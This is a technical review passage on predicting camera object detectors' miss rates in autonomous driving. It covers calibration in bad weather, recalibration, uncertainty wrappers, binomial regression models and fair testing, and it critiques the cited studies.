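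One of their results bears more directly on missed objects. They sorted everyday photographs by uncertainty and measured Faster R-CNN's average precision in each group. As uncertainty rose, average precision fell, and images with worse damage tended to have higher uncertainty. Scores can therefore indicate performance as well as unfamiliarity. But average precision depends on both missed objects and false boxes, and a trend across large groups of images is weak evidence of whether the detector has missed something in a particular frame.

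### Calibration in bad weather

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports both calibration error and detection rates for real bad weather, so we can check whether one changes with the other.

The study trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness from another dataset, ACDC, without further training. The table compares clear weather with night. Calibration error covers boxes of all four classes (cars, buses, trucks and people), while precision and detection rate cover only people.

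| Detector | Calibration error, clear → night | Precision for people, clear → night | Detection rate for people, clear → night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 → 0.014 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 → 0.014 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.54 → 0.32 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 → 0.014 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.55 → 0.36 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 → 0.256 | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.59 → 0.39 |
| DETR | 0.438 → 0.579 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.55 → 0.31 |

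YOLOv8m found 54% of the people by day and 32% at night, yet the boxes it reported for people were slightly more often correct at night, and its calibration error was lower. All three YOLO models also had a lower calibration error in every kind of bad weather than in clear conditions. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO models' confidence is more reliable across weather. That is a fair description of the reported boxes, but it would be dangerous to take it as evidence that the models detect most of the people in the street.

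For Faster R-CNN and DETR, calibration error rose at night as detection rates fell. This pattern did not hold across the other weather types, so calibration error is not a reliable gauge of misses, even a rough one, for these detectors. In fog, Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 0.202 to 0.244 while its detection rate, averaged over the four classes, improved from 0.64 to 0.69. The foggy images contained only 23 buses, but the average still rises slightly without them. Faster R-CNN's calibration error was highest in rain, at 0.284, but its average detection rate was lowest at night, at 0.43.

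The bad-weather images come from a different dataset from the clear ones, so more than the weather changed. Mahin and colleagues also state no score cut-off for the boxes in their calibration error, and the cut-off can change that error a great deal. Oksuz and colleagues showed this by adding one-pixel dummy boxes with a score of zero to a detector's output. The dummies were never correct, so their scores were perfectly calibrated, and adding more of them lowered the calibration error without improving the detector. If the YOLO figures include thousands of boxes scored near zero, they may make the scores look better calibrated than they are for the boxes a planner would receive.

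The older study by Oksuz and colleagues, which did apply a threshold, found similar results. They measured detection error with a single figure that combines false boxes, missed objects and badly placed boxes. When they degraded the BDD45K images, this error rose from 73.1% to 83.0% for Faster R-CNN, even though the detector could reject the worst images. Its calibration error, measured in a way that also accounts for how well the boxes fit, fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. ATSS showed the same pattern.

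The 73.1% is not a miss rate. The paper's main results do not separate missed objects from wrong boxes, so they do not show whether Taylor and colleagues were right to summarize most of the errors as misses.

### What recalibration can repair

When calibration is poor, as with DETR above, an obvious remedy is to correct the scores. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) studied corrections that are applied after training and need little computation. One of these, isotonic regression, uses annotated images to fit a step function that maps old scores to new ones and never decreases. If boxes scored around 0.9 are correct 70% of the time, the function changes 0.9 to about 0.7. On everyday photographs, they found that isotonic regression gave a calibration error more than 7 percentage points lower than Cal-DETR, a recent method that builds calibration into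 training.

Recalibrating scores with a rising staircase function never ranks a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one of the same class, and it adds no boxes. It may raise some discarded boxes above a fixed threshold, but lowering the threshold would keep the same boxes. Results on driving images fit this. When Oksuz and colleagues recalibrated Faster R-CNN on BDD45K with a straight line instead of a staircase, calibration error fell from 26.5% to 9.8%, and the combined detection error stayed at 73.5%.

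In the simulated fog test, where recalibration improved the scores but not the boxes, Kuzucu and colleagues used unchanged the score thresholds they had chosen on validation images similar to the training data. As Taylor and colleagues point out, thresholds chosen this way do not guarantee any particular miss rate in fog.

### Discarding doubtful boxes

Scores and related uncertainty estimates are good at a different task, finding false boxes among the reported ones. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user limit the share of correct boxes the system may discard, for example to at most 5%. The method then looks for the threshold that removes the most false boxes within that limit. It combines a measure of how evenly the detector spreads its confidence over the classes with a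 measure of how unsure the detector is about the edges of the box.

When allowed to discard 5% of correct boxes, the method removed about 72% of false boxes on the KITTI driving dataset, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. Keeping 98% of correct boxes instead of 95% roughly halved the number of false boxes caught, because many correct and false boxes look equally uncertain.

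Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues call this failure recognition, and their paper opens with the observation that detectors often miss objects. But their method can only remove boxes, so, as they point out, recall can only fall or stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 600 of 1,000 objects. If the method discards 5% of the correct boxes, 570 remain and the miss rate rises from 40% to 43%. The budget limits only the 30 new misses, not the 400 objects the detector had already missed. A regulator who read "a 5% budget for missed objects" as a 5% miss rate would greatly underestimate how many objects go undetected.

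### How scores respond to blur and distance

Confidence scores can still fall when input conditions worsen. In *Exploring Credibility Scoring Metrics of Perception Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Khandal and Vidyarthi (2021) ran YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, on road images with added blur and noise. The average score of the reported boxes was 0.953 on clean images, 0.922 with noise, 0.887 with blur and 0.858 with both.

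Average confidence fell only from 0.953 on normal images to 0.858 on degraded ones, while an error measure that combined false boxes and missed objects nearly doubled, from 0.141 to about 0.27. An operator who did not know the normal average would probably not be alarmed by 0.858. In a separate test with artificial fog, mean average precision was 0.793 in light fog and 0.165 in dense fog. Khandal and Vidyarthi did not report average confidence for the foggy images, so we don't know whether it also fell sharply.

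The average confidence over reported boxes can also rise when the detector loses an object. Suppose, in another invented example, that a detector finds three cars and scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.70. When the image blurs, the scores of the two nearer cars drop to 0.85 and 0.75, and the detector no longer reports a box for the far car. The average rises to 0.80, although the detection rate has fallen from 3/3 to 2/3. The hardest objects have the lowest scores, so they are usually the first to disappear from the average.

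Distance has much the same effect as blur. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a car that fills 200 × 150 pixels at 10 m but only about 25 × 18 at 80 m, roughly one sixty-seventh of the area. The paper examines how scores vary with distance in four datasets, of which only KITTI shows driving. A separate program estimated distance from each image on a scale from 0 (nearest) to 1 (farthest). Beyond about 0.7, many of YOLOv11's correct boxes had scores of only 0.3 to 0.6.

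A low score therefore means something different for a distant car than for a near one. If a detector finds several cars far ahead on a long straight road, these correct detections will make its average score low. A monitor that ignored distance could wrongly flag this as a failure.

Kassem Sbeyti and Klein used the pattern to set a different score threshold for each distance. They fitted the thresholds on annotated images to gain as many correct boxes as possible without adding many false ones. In the best case, the detector gained 95 correct boxes for every false one. This raises the detection rate a little and shows that a score is more informative when one also knows the input conditions.

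This method cannot recover many of the distant objects that a detector misses. Kassem Sbeyti and Klein counted the objects for which another detector, EfficientDet, produced no matching box with a score of at least 0.1. In all four datasets, these objects were more common beyond 0.7 on the distance scale, and no threshold above 0.1 can recover them. The method also measures distance from the pixels inside a reported box, so it cannot help with a pedestrian who has no box.

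## How is a model that predicts detection rate from input conditions built?

Predicting a detection rate from input conditions is ordinary regression. An engineer measures the rate on annotated frames in many known conditions, then fits a model that maps conditions to rate. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to predict and which inputs to use, and in testing the model fairly.

### The procedure

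1. Freeze the detector, including its weights, score threshold, matching rule and list of classes.
2. Run it on annotated frames from many drives that cover the conditions the vehicle will meet.
3. For each frame, count the objects present (n) and the objects found (k).
4. Describe each frame's conditions in numbers, using only information the vehicle will have while driving.
5. Fit a model that predicts the detection rate from those numbers.
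6. Test the model on drives it has not seen.

After step 4, the data might look like this invented sample:

| Drive | Fog | Night | Present, n | Found, k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |

The detector has to stay frozen because the fitted model applies only to that detector. Li and colleagues ran three detectors on the same road images with artificial weather. YOLO11s had the best F1 in clear conditions (0.782) but the worst in moderate fog and deep darkness (0.643, against 0.663 and 0.667 for the other two). Predictions of whether a detector would reach an F1 of 0.65 were wrong 34.5% of the time when based on another detector's measurements, and 0.95% of the time when based on its own. Changing the score threshold also requires a new fit.

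Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, carried out all six steps in CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran YOLOv3 with a score threshold of 0.5 on images of pedestrians up to 25 m away. A pedestrian counted as found if a predicted box overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.25. For every pedestrian, they recorded distance, occlusion (how much other objects hid the person), and the simulated fog, rain, cloud and sun position. This produced about two million data points.

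### What the model should predict

The natural target is k/n, the fraction of objects found, because it is the detection rate itself. But the fraction alone doesn't show how many objects there were. Finding 1 of 2 and finding 10 of 20 both give 0.5, though the second is much stronger evidence, so it is better to keep k and n as a pair. Even then, the target leaves out false alarms and doesn't distinguish a missed child at 10 m from a missed van at 80 m.

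Many studies predict something else, and each alternative loses information about misses.

| Target | What it loses |
|---|---|
| F1 | Whether the errors are misses or false alarms. An F1 of 0.72 can mean a detection rate of 0.6 with a precision of 0.9, or the reverse. |
| mAP | The score threshold in use, and with it the detection rate at that threshold. |
| Yes/no: at least one miss | The number of misses. Crowding alone also makes a "yes" more likely. |
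| Mean IoU of the found objects | Every missed object. |

How much the choice of metric matters depends on the conditions. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that as fog thickened, recall in drone detection dropped much more sharply than precision, and mAP closely followed recall. A model of mAP would therefore have ranked those fog conditions in roughly the right order, though it would not have given the detection rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that the boxes a detector still got right kept a mean IoU of about 0.75 at all ten fog levels, even as recall collapsed, so a model of box quality would have missed the collapse.

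Martí-Pérez (2025), in *Predictability in Autonomous Driving Systems*, describes a Renault-funded project that aims to predict the mean IoU of traffic-sign detections in each frame. If a missed sign counts as zero, misses lower this mean, but so do loosely fitting boxes. A mean of 0.4 could come from detecting half the signs with an IoU of 0.8 or all of them with an IoU of 0.4.

Size can also distort a target. Venkataramanan, Facktor and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Object-Detection Algorithms*, predicted this score for each image:

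S = Σ wᵢ √(IoUᵢ × pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the detector gave to the correct class, and wᵢ is the object's share of the total area of all annotated boxes. Suppose a truck's box is 19 times as large as a bicycle's. A detector that boxes the truck perfectly and misses the bicycle scores 0.95, although its detection rate is 0.5.

A success rate may count false alarms as well as misses, which makes it different from a detection rate. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) estimated a pedestrian detector's probability of success at each place along a route, and counted both misses and false alarms as failures. With 8 pedestrians found, 1 missed and 3 false alarms, their success rate is 8/12 = 0.67, while the detection rate is 8/9 = 0.89.

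### Which conditions to use as inputs

Weather records are cheap and available before a trip starts. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) matched each nuScenes recording with the nearest weather station and took its temperature, humidity, rainfall, wind, cloud cover and visibility, among other readings. These readings were only weakly related to whether a detector found a pedestrian. One likely reason is that a station several kilometres away cannot register a patch of fog on the road or drops on the lens.

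Each kind of weather should be a separate input. Mahin and colleagues found that the mAP of YOLO11m held up in fog but fell by about 24% in both rain and snow. They found the largest drops overall at night. A model with a single "bad weather" input would average the effects of different kinds of weather and get most of them wrong.

**Vehicle sensors** supply speed, turning rate, time and position. Speed can stand in for motion blur. Position allows a different approach, in which the model looks up how the detector performed on earlier visits to the same place. Gurău and colleagues tried this with GPS alone and with a system that also picked out earlier images resembling the current one. Their records could capture fixed sources of error, such as a bike rack that the detector kept mistaking for a person.

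**Image statistics** describe the image the camera received. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty for Mobile Robot Object Detection* (Ronan, Wang and Wang, 2025) uses three, which are brightness (the mean pixel value of the greyscale image), contrast (the root-mean-square spread of the colour values) and the total length of the edges in the image, and adds the robot's speed as a fourth input. Image statistics are quick to compute but ambiguous, because a black lorry directly ahead can darken an image much as nightfall does.

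Venkataramanan and colleagues used 60 statistics instead. They passed each image through 12 filters, which respond to light and dark patterns at three scales and four angles, and summarised each filter's output in every 50 × 50-pixel patch with five numbers. They then averaged these numbers over the image, giving more weight to patches where objects usually appear, so glare high in the sky counts for less than glare on the road.

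**Learned embeddings** are lists of numbers that a large neural network computes from an image. Li and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and reduced its output to 32 numbers. An embedding can capture things nobody thought to measure, such as a street lined with parked cars. But an engineer cannot tell directly from the numbers whether an image is foggy or dark, and a model may use them to recognise a particular street rather than a condition that also occurs elsewhere.

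The inputs that best predict detection rate are often unavailable while the vehicle is driving. Distance, apparent size and occlusion mattered most for the camera detectors that Kuznietsov and colleagues tested, but these values came from the annotations, so they can only be used to explain errors afterwards.

Measuring such properties on the reported boxes biases the measurements. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians but only 3% of fully visible ones, so its boxes understated how cluttered the street was. The bias also made the paper's method for recognising heavy occlusion look slightly better than it was, with an AUROC of 0.909 on the pedestrians the detector had found and 0.888 on all annotated pedestrians.

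*PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for use in simulators, recommends reporting performance separately for different levels of occlusion. One can also fit a model that includes distance and occlusion, then average its predictions over the values typical of the road. The averaged prediction uses only information available to the car, provided the typical values come from annotated data.

Martí-Pérez's planned "predict-before-you-detect" model also takes the detector's raw class confidence as an input, so despite its name, it can only make a prediction after the detector has run.

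### Binomial logistic regression

The simplest suitable model treats each object as a coin toss that comes up "found" with probability r, where r depends on the conditions. Suppose a fit gives

ln(r / (1 − r)) = 2.2 − 0.8 · fog − 1.1 · night

where fog and night are each 0 or 1. The left side is the logit of r, the logarithm of the odds that the detector finds an object. To get r, call the right side z and compute r = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

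| Conditions | z | Predicted detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Fog by day | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Clear night | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Fog at night | 0.3 | 0.57 |

The logit keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. Fog multiplies the odds of detection by e^−0.8 ≈ 0.45 both day and night, which lowers the detection rate by 10 percentage points by day and 18 at night. If the data show a larger drop at night than this model predicts, one can add a fog × night term.

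To find the three coefficients, software looks for the values that make the observed counts most probable. For frame i, with nᵢ objects present and a predicted rate rᵢ, the probability of finding exactly kᵢ is

P(kᵢ) = C(nᵢ, kᵢ) · rᵢ^kᵢ · (1 − rᵢ)^(nᵢ − kᵢ)

where C(nᵢ, kᵢ) is the number of ways to choose kᵢ objects from nᵢ. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all frames. In practice the software maximises its logarithm:

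log-likelihood = Σ [ kᵢ ln rᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ) ] + constant

In the sample data, the detector found 6 of 10 objects on drive C, in fog at night. This result has a probability of 0.25 if the true detection rate is 0.57, but only 0.01 if it is 0.90. Results like this therefore make the coefficients for fog and night negative.

This formula gives every object equal weight, so the model estimates the pooled detection rate. Dividing each frame's term by nᵢ makes the model estimate the average over frames instead.

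Fitting the model to data with one row per object, marked found or missed, gives the same coefficients, and each row can include the object's distance or size.

### Why even a perfect model is often far off

Suppose the true detection rate is 0.8 and the model predicts it exactly. In a frame with two objects, the detector can find both, one or neither, so the observed rate is 1, 0.5 or 0, and the prediction is always off by at least 0.2.

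If misses are independent, the observed rate has a standard deviation of

√( r(1 − r) / n )

If detections are independent and the expected detection rate r is 0.8, the standard deviation of the observed rate in a frame is 0.28 with 2 objects and 0.09 with 20. No model based on conditions can remove this scatter, so it limits how accurately such a model can predict the rate in an individual frame.

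The floor can hide the difference between a perfect model and a useless one. Suppose the true rates across conditions have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The table compares root-mean-square errors per frame.

| Objects per frame | Perfect model | Always predicting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

With two objects per frame, perfect knowledge of the detection rate reduces the error by only about 6%. In that setting, an error of 0.27 is not a reason to reject a model, and a model that only slightly outperforms a constant prediction may still have learned a lot.

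A better test is to group frames with similar predictions and compare their pooled detection rate with the predicted rate. For example, 500 frames with two objects each contain 1,000 objects. If the predicted rate is 0.8 for every frame, the pooled rate should fall within about 0.025 of 0.8 in 95% of such tests, provided the model is right and misses are independent. A pooled rate of 0.70 would be clear evidence against the model.

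### When misses come in clusters

Misses are often not independent. Dirt on the lens can affect every object in a frame, and a bus can hide a group of pedestrians. The binomial model then underestimates the scatter, and the standard errors of its coefficients are too small.

A beta-binomial model allows for this by letting the detection rate differ between frames with the same recorded conditions. It draws a rate for each frame from a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, and then draws the number of finds from a binomial with that rate. The mean rate μ can depend on fog and night through the same logit formula as before. One extra parameter, ρ, measures how strongly the outcomes for two objects in the same frame are correlated:

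variance of k/n = μ(1 − μ)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With μ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation for 20 objects rises from 0.09 to 0.15. Adding more objects no longer averages the noise away, and even a very crowded frame has a standard deviation of about 0.13.

To check whether the extra parameter is needed, one can average (k − nr)² / (nr(1 − r)) over all frames. The mean should be close to 1 if the binomial model is right. A value well above 1 suggests that misses are clustered or that the model is missing a condition.

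Gurău and colleagues also used a beta distribution, but to describe what is known about the success rate at a single place. For a new place, they treated every success rate as equally likely, which corresponds to a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. Each success adds 1 to the first parameter and each failure adds 1 to the second. After 8 successes in 10 events, the parameters are 9 and 3, and the estimated rate is 9/12 = 0.75. This is lower than the raw rate of 0.80, but the gap shrinks as visits accumulate. The calculation still assumes that events at one place are independent once the success rate is known.

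Neither approach deals with errors that persist from one frame to the next. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) studied this in the recognition of traffic signs as a car approached them. One method tested in the paper multiplied the error probabilities of successive frames as if the errors were independent, so three frames with a 10% chance of error each would give a combined chance of 0.1%. The method was highly overconfident because haze or a steamed-up lens causes the same mistake in frame after frame.

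### When to use a more flexible model

Logistic regression is a good first choice when there are only a few conditions and each has a fairly steady effect. It needs little data, and an engineer can check whether each coefficient has a sensible sign.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the data with yes/no questions such as "is the distance above 30 m?". It suits tables with many inputs that interact or have sudden effects. Kuznietsov and colleagues used one to predict, from about two dozen properties, whether a detector would find each pedestrian. However, a forest cannot extend a trend beyond its training data. If the densest fog in that data had a visibility of 100 m, the forest will predict much the same detection rate at 50 m as at 100 m.

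Support vector regression fits a smooth curve and ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. It can work with small datasets and dozens of image statistics. Venkataramanan and colleagues used 60 statistics and 172 training images. Standard support vector regression doesn't use n, so one has to weight the frames by hand. Its output can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so Venkataramanan and colleagues clipped it to that range.

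A Gaussian process is most useful when measurements are few and hard to obtain and the conditions vary smoothly. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, and its settings determine how fast the similarity fades as conditions move apart. With the settings Li and colleagues chose, two fog levels an eighth of the full range apart have a correlation of 0.87, and two levels half the range apart have a correlation of only 0.11. The model also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. After seven measurements with different amounts of fog and darkness, it estimated an F1 of 0.658 at one untested setting, with a standard deviation of 0.078, which meant a 54% chance of reaching the required 0.65. The measured value was 0.643. Such uncertainties can also guide the choice of what to test next. Computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of measurements, so a standard Gaussian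 process is poorly suited to hundreds of thousands of frames.

Neural networks make sense when the input is an image or an embedding and there is plenty of varied data. Li and colleagues trained one with only two hidden layers, of 96 and 64 units. It estimates F1 from a single clear image for all 729 combinations of nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain. They trained it on F1, but a network can also output r and be trained with the binomial likelihood above, which correctly handles frames with different numbers of objects. A network has no obvious advantage on small tables. Ronan and colleagues got slightly better results from a random forest on a table with four inputs and 864 rows.

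### Uncertainty wrappers

The models so far give a best estimate, but a safety engineer may prefer a figure that the true detection rate is unlikely to fall below. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed a method for providing one. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program that treats the original model as a black box and estimates, from the current conditions, how likely the model's output is to be wrong. *A Framework for Building Uncertainty Wrappers for AI/ML-Based Data-Driven Components* (Kläs and Jöckel, 2020) later described how to build a wrapper. In the CARLA study, the possible error was failing to detect a given pedestrian, so the wrapper in effect estimated a miss rate.

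The wrapper first fits a decision tree to training data. The tree might split the cases by whether the pedestrian is more than 15 m away, then by whether the fog is dense. The fitting procedure picks the splits that best separate found pedestrians from missed ones. Each path ends in a leaf, a group of cases with similar conditions.

The tree then sorts a separate calibration dataset, and the counts in each leaf come only from this dataset. If the questions and the counts both came from the training data, the leaves would look more distinct than they are. Groß and colleagues allowed at most eight questions in a row and cut back the tree until every leaf had at least 200 calibration cases. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) applied the method to blood-cell classification and set the minimum at 200 or 50, depending on the cell type.

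Finally, the wrapper replaces the observed rate in each leaf with a conservative bound. Suppose the detector found 180 of the 200 objects in a leaf, a rate of 0.90. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate r_low at which a result this good or better would be just barely plausible:

P(180 or more found of 200 | r_low) = 1 − confidence level

| Confidence level | Lower bound on the detection rate | Upper bound on the miss rate |
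|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.858 | 0.142 |
| 99% | 0.840 | 0.160 |
| 99.9% | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| 99.99% | 0.800 | 0.200 |

More data narrow the gap. With 1,800 of 2,000 found, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.88.

The confidence level applies to each leaf separately. In a tree with 50 leaves and 95% bounds, two or three of the bounds could be too optimistic by chance. This is one reason to choose a stricter level, and Gerber and colleagues used 99.99%. However, the stricter bounds are no longer good estimates of the average, so the observed rates are better for predicting how many objects the detector will miss on a whole route.

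The bound also assumes independent cases. Suppose the 200 objects in the leaf are 20 pedestrians who each appear in ten frames, and the detector finds each of them either every time or never. The evidence is then 18 pedestrians detected out of 20, and the 95% bound drops from 0.858 to 0.717.

The mix of conditions in the calibration data also matters. Gerber and colleagues trained the tree on evenly varied weather so that the training data included enough rare conditions, but they calibrated it on weather drawn from ten years of German observations. A leaf labelled "fog" may include both mist and dense fog, and its detection rate is right only if the two occur in the same proportions in the calibration data as on the road.

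A wrapper can also allow for the chance that the vehicle has left the conditions it was designed for. Kläs and Sembach assume that the model's output is always wrong outside those conditions. If the vehicle is 95% likely to be within them and the leaf's bound is 0.818, the combined figure is 0.95 × 0.818 ≈ 0.78.

A decision tree is easy to inspect, but its estimates jump at each split. If it splits at 15 m, a pedestrian at 14.9 m and one at 15.1 m may get very different predicted detection rates. Gerber and colleagues compared the single tree with smoother alternatives, including a random forest, using the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The forest scored 0.119 and the single tree 0.122.

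They nevertheless considered the forest less attractive in many cases, because the unreliability part of its score was 0.113, compared with 0.0007 for the tree. This comparison is probably unfair. The standard calculation groups cases with identical predictions and compares each prediction with the group's observed rate. A tree makes few distinct predictions, so its groups are large. A smoother model may give almost every case its own prediction. The observed rate in a group of one is either 0 or 1, so any moderate prediction looks unreliable. For one of the other smooth models, unreliability accounted for 0.16238 of a total score of 0.16239, which is what groups of one would produce. Grouping similar predictions together would show whether the forest is really less reliable.

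### Testing the model fairly

A common mistake is to split frames at random between training and test sets. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a model can do well on the test set by memorising scenes from the training set. Ten minutes of fog recorded at ten frames a second gives 6,000 frames, but they all come from one drive.

Ronan and colleagues drove a small robot car towards a stop sign many times and recorded how far the detector's confidence fell below its level in ideal conditions. Each row of data covered 10 cm of one run. They randomly assigned 80% of the rows to training and the rest to testing, so rows from the same run could end up in both sets, which weakens the test. They also drew random samples in which the same row could occur more than once. If they did this before splitting, as their description suggests, some test rows were exact copies of training rows.

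The remedy is to keep each drive whole when splitting the data, but the right split depends on the intended use. Gurău and colleagues drove one route eight times over six months, then fitted the model on seven drives and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each drive. This shows how well a model works on a familiar route on a new day. Li and colleagues held out frames from drives that also supplied training frames, which tests new views on a known drive but doesn't test new routes. A company that wants to expand to another city needs to hold out whole cities.

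Error margins should be calculated by resampling the same units. *Occlusion for Free* repeatedly resampled whole pedestrians, and Li and colleagues resampled whole drives. Resampling single frames would make the margins too narrow.

Incomplete labels are harder to fix, and they can inflate the measured detection rate. Suppose 100 pedestrians are present but the annotators mark only 80. If the detector finds 60 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20, the measured detection rate is 60/80 = 0.75, while the true rate is 65/100 = 0.65. The error is likely to be largest in fog and darkness, where annotators also struggle to see, so the model may underestimate how much these conditions reduce the detection rate.

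Gurău and colleagues couldn't annotate 70,000 frames by hand, so they used a lidar detector's output as labels. On a smaller dataset with 3,627 hand-marked pedestrians, F1 scores based on the lidar labels agreed well with those based on the hand labels. But they suspected that the stronger of their two camera detectors had been penalised for finding people the lidar had missed. Adding artificial weather to clear images avoids this problem because the labels come from the original images, but the fog is only simulated.

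Tuning on test data makes results look better than they are. Venkataramanan and colleagues' model has a setting that controls how closely it follows the training data. They chose the value that worked best on their 50 test images, then reported the error on the same images. They could have avoided this problem by reserving a third set of drives for choosing such settings.

Every test should also include a constant prediction, usually the average of the training data, for comparison. Ronan and colleagues did this. Their random forest had a typical error of 0.0449, a modest improvement on the 0.0540 from always predicting the mean. For Gerber and colleagues' pedestrians, a constant prediction would have had a Brier score of 0.203, so the tree's 0.122 is a large improvement.

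A single constant may still be too easy to beat, because if some drives are harder than others, a model can do better just by recognising the drive. Li and colleagues therefore compared their model with the average for each drive. The average correctly predicted whether a detector would reach the required F1 in 66.0% of cases, and their model did so in 77.8%.

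## How accurate are predictions from image quality and scene descriptions?

Predictions from image quality, weather and scene type have been poor for single images and better for averages over many images. Several studies report no baseline, so it is hard to tell whether their models learned anything useful. Before the idea was applied to detectors, researchers used regression to estimate how easily a human driver would notice a pedestrian.

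### Scores for single images

Venkataramanan and colleagues tested whether the visible quality of a road image predicts how well a detector performs on it. Their dataset, LIVE-RoadImpairs, contains 789 frames from video recorded with an iPhone 8. They labelled each frame by eye for flaws such as night, rain, snow, motion blur, direct sunlight and poor focus, and one frame could have several. For the 111 "oily" images, they spread a thin layer of plant oil on the lens to imitate fingerprints.

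They annotated 172 of the images for training and 50 for testing, marking vehicles, bicycles, stop signs and fire hydrants but not pedestrians. They then ran YOLOv3 and gave each image the accuracy score S described earlier, which combines box overlap, the probability of the correct class and object size. The paper calls 1 − S the "failure rate", but it is not a miss rate. If YOLOv3 found every object with an IoU of 0.7 and a class probability of 0.7, the failure rate would be 0.3 even though YOLOv3 had missed nothing.

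The inputs were the 60 image statistics described earlier, called log-Gabor features. To weight each part of the image, the researchers calculated how often each pixel had fallen inside an annotated box in the training images, then smoothed the resulting map. A support vector regression then predicted a score from the weighted averages.

On the 50 test images, the mean error was 0.26, and 38% of the predictions fell within 0.2 of the true score. The paper gives no baseline, but if the true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 would give a mean error of 0.25 and put 40% of the guesses within 0.2. The real scores may have had a different spread, so this comparison does not prove the model useless, but the reported figures are no evidence that it can distinguish high-scoring images from low-scoring ones. The error on new images would probably be larger, because the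 researchers tuned the model's regularisation on the same 50 images.

Venkataramanan and colleagues argue that error per image is an unfair test because failure rates describe sets of images. They therefore compared each prediction with the average true score for that type of flaw. Images with several flaws counted several times, which gave 61 comparisons. The median difference was 18.8%, and 79% of the predictions came within 30% of the average.

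Predicting the same value every time does nearly as well on this test. Going by the averages in the paper, a constant prediction of 0.70 would have given a median difference of 18.6%, with 64% of the comparisons within 30%. Choosing 0.70 requires knowing the test results, but the researchers had also used the test images to tune their model.

The table shows some of the averages.

| Flaw | Mean true score | Test images | Mean prediction | Images in the whole dataset |
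|---|---|---|---|---|
| None visible | 0.84 | 7 | 0.75 | 172 |
| Out of focus | 0.39 | 6 | 0.43 | 91 |
| Night | 0.45 | 10 | 0.44 | 164 |
| Oily lens | 0.78 | 8 | 0.60 | 111 |
| Slight motion blur | 0.90 | 2 | 0.59 | 68 |
| Light rain | 0.59 | 8 | 0.64 | 89 |
| Heavy rain | 0.06 | 3 | 0.56 | 19 |

In each row, the mean prediction uses images from the whole dataset, including the training set. The mean true score seems to use only test images, because the paper gives no true score for heavy snow, and the only heavy-snow image was in the training set.

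For heavy rain, the true score of 0.06 therefore comes from three images, while the prediction of 0.56 comes from 19, ten of which were training images, so the gap of 0.50 is not the model's error on the same images. The paper mentions three outliers among its 61 comparisons, and these may well be the three heavy-rain images. If so, the model predicted far too high a score where YOLOv3 did worst. Three images are too few to tell whether the rain or something else in them was responsible.

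The model did get the order of severity right. Four flaws had a severe and a mild version, and its average prediction was lower for the severe version of each, although only one image showed severe snow.

Ronan and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment and did report a baseline. In the stop-sign runs described earlier, they varied the background, the room lighting and the speed of the robot car along a 2 m track. They had tuned the detector, SSD-MobileNet, on pictures of that sign. They used contrast, brightness, edge length and speed to predict how much confidence the detector would lose compared with ideal conditions at the same distance from the sign.

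The random forest explained about 31% of the variance in this loss (1 − 0.0449² / 0.0540²), as its typical error was 0.0449, compared with 0.0540 for always predicting the mean. The 31% may be too high, because rows from the same run could be in both the training and test data. Brightness was among the most useful inputs in both the forest and a neural network, and speed was the least useful, but the four inputs did not differ much in usefulness.

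Prediction was also easier in the experiment than it would be in real driving. Ronan and colleagues removed the effect of distance by comparing scores at equal distances, which a vehicle cannot do for a sign it has not detected. They also dropped some distances where glare had probably made the losses unusually large, although such a model should be able to handle glare. The reported errors imply that confidence fell by only about 0.06 on average. A drop that small would rarely push a clear detection below the threshold, so the study provides little evidence about when a detector misses a sign altogether.

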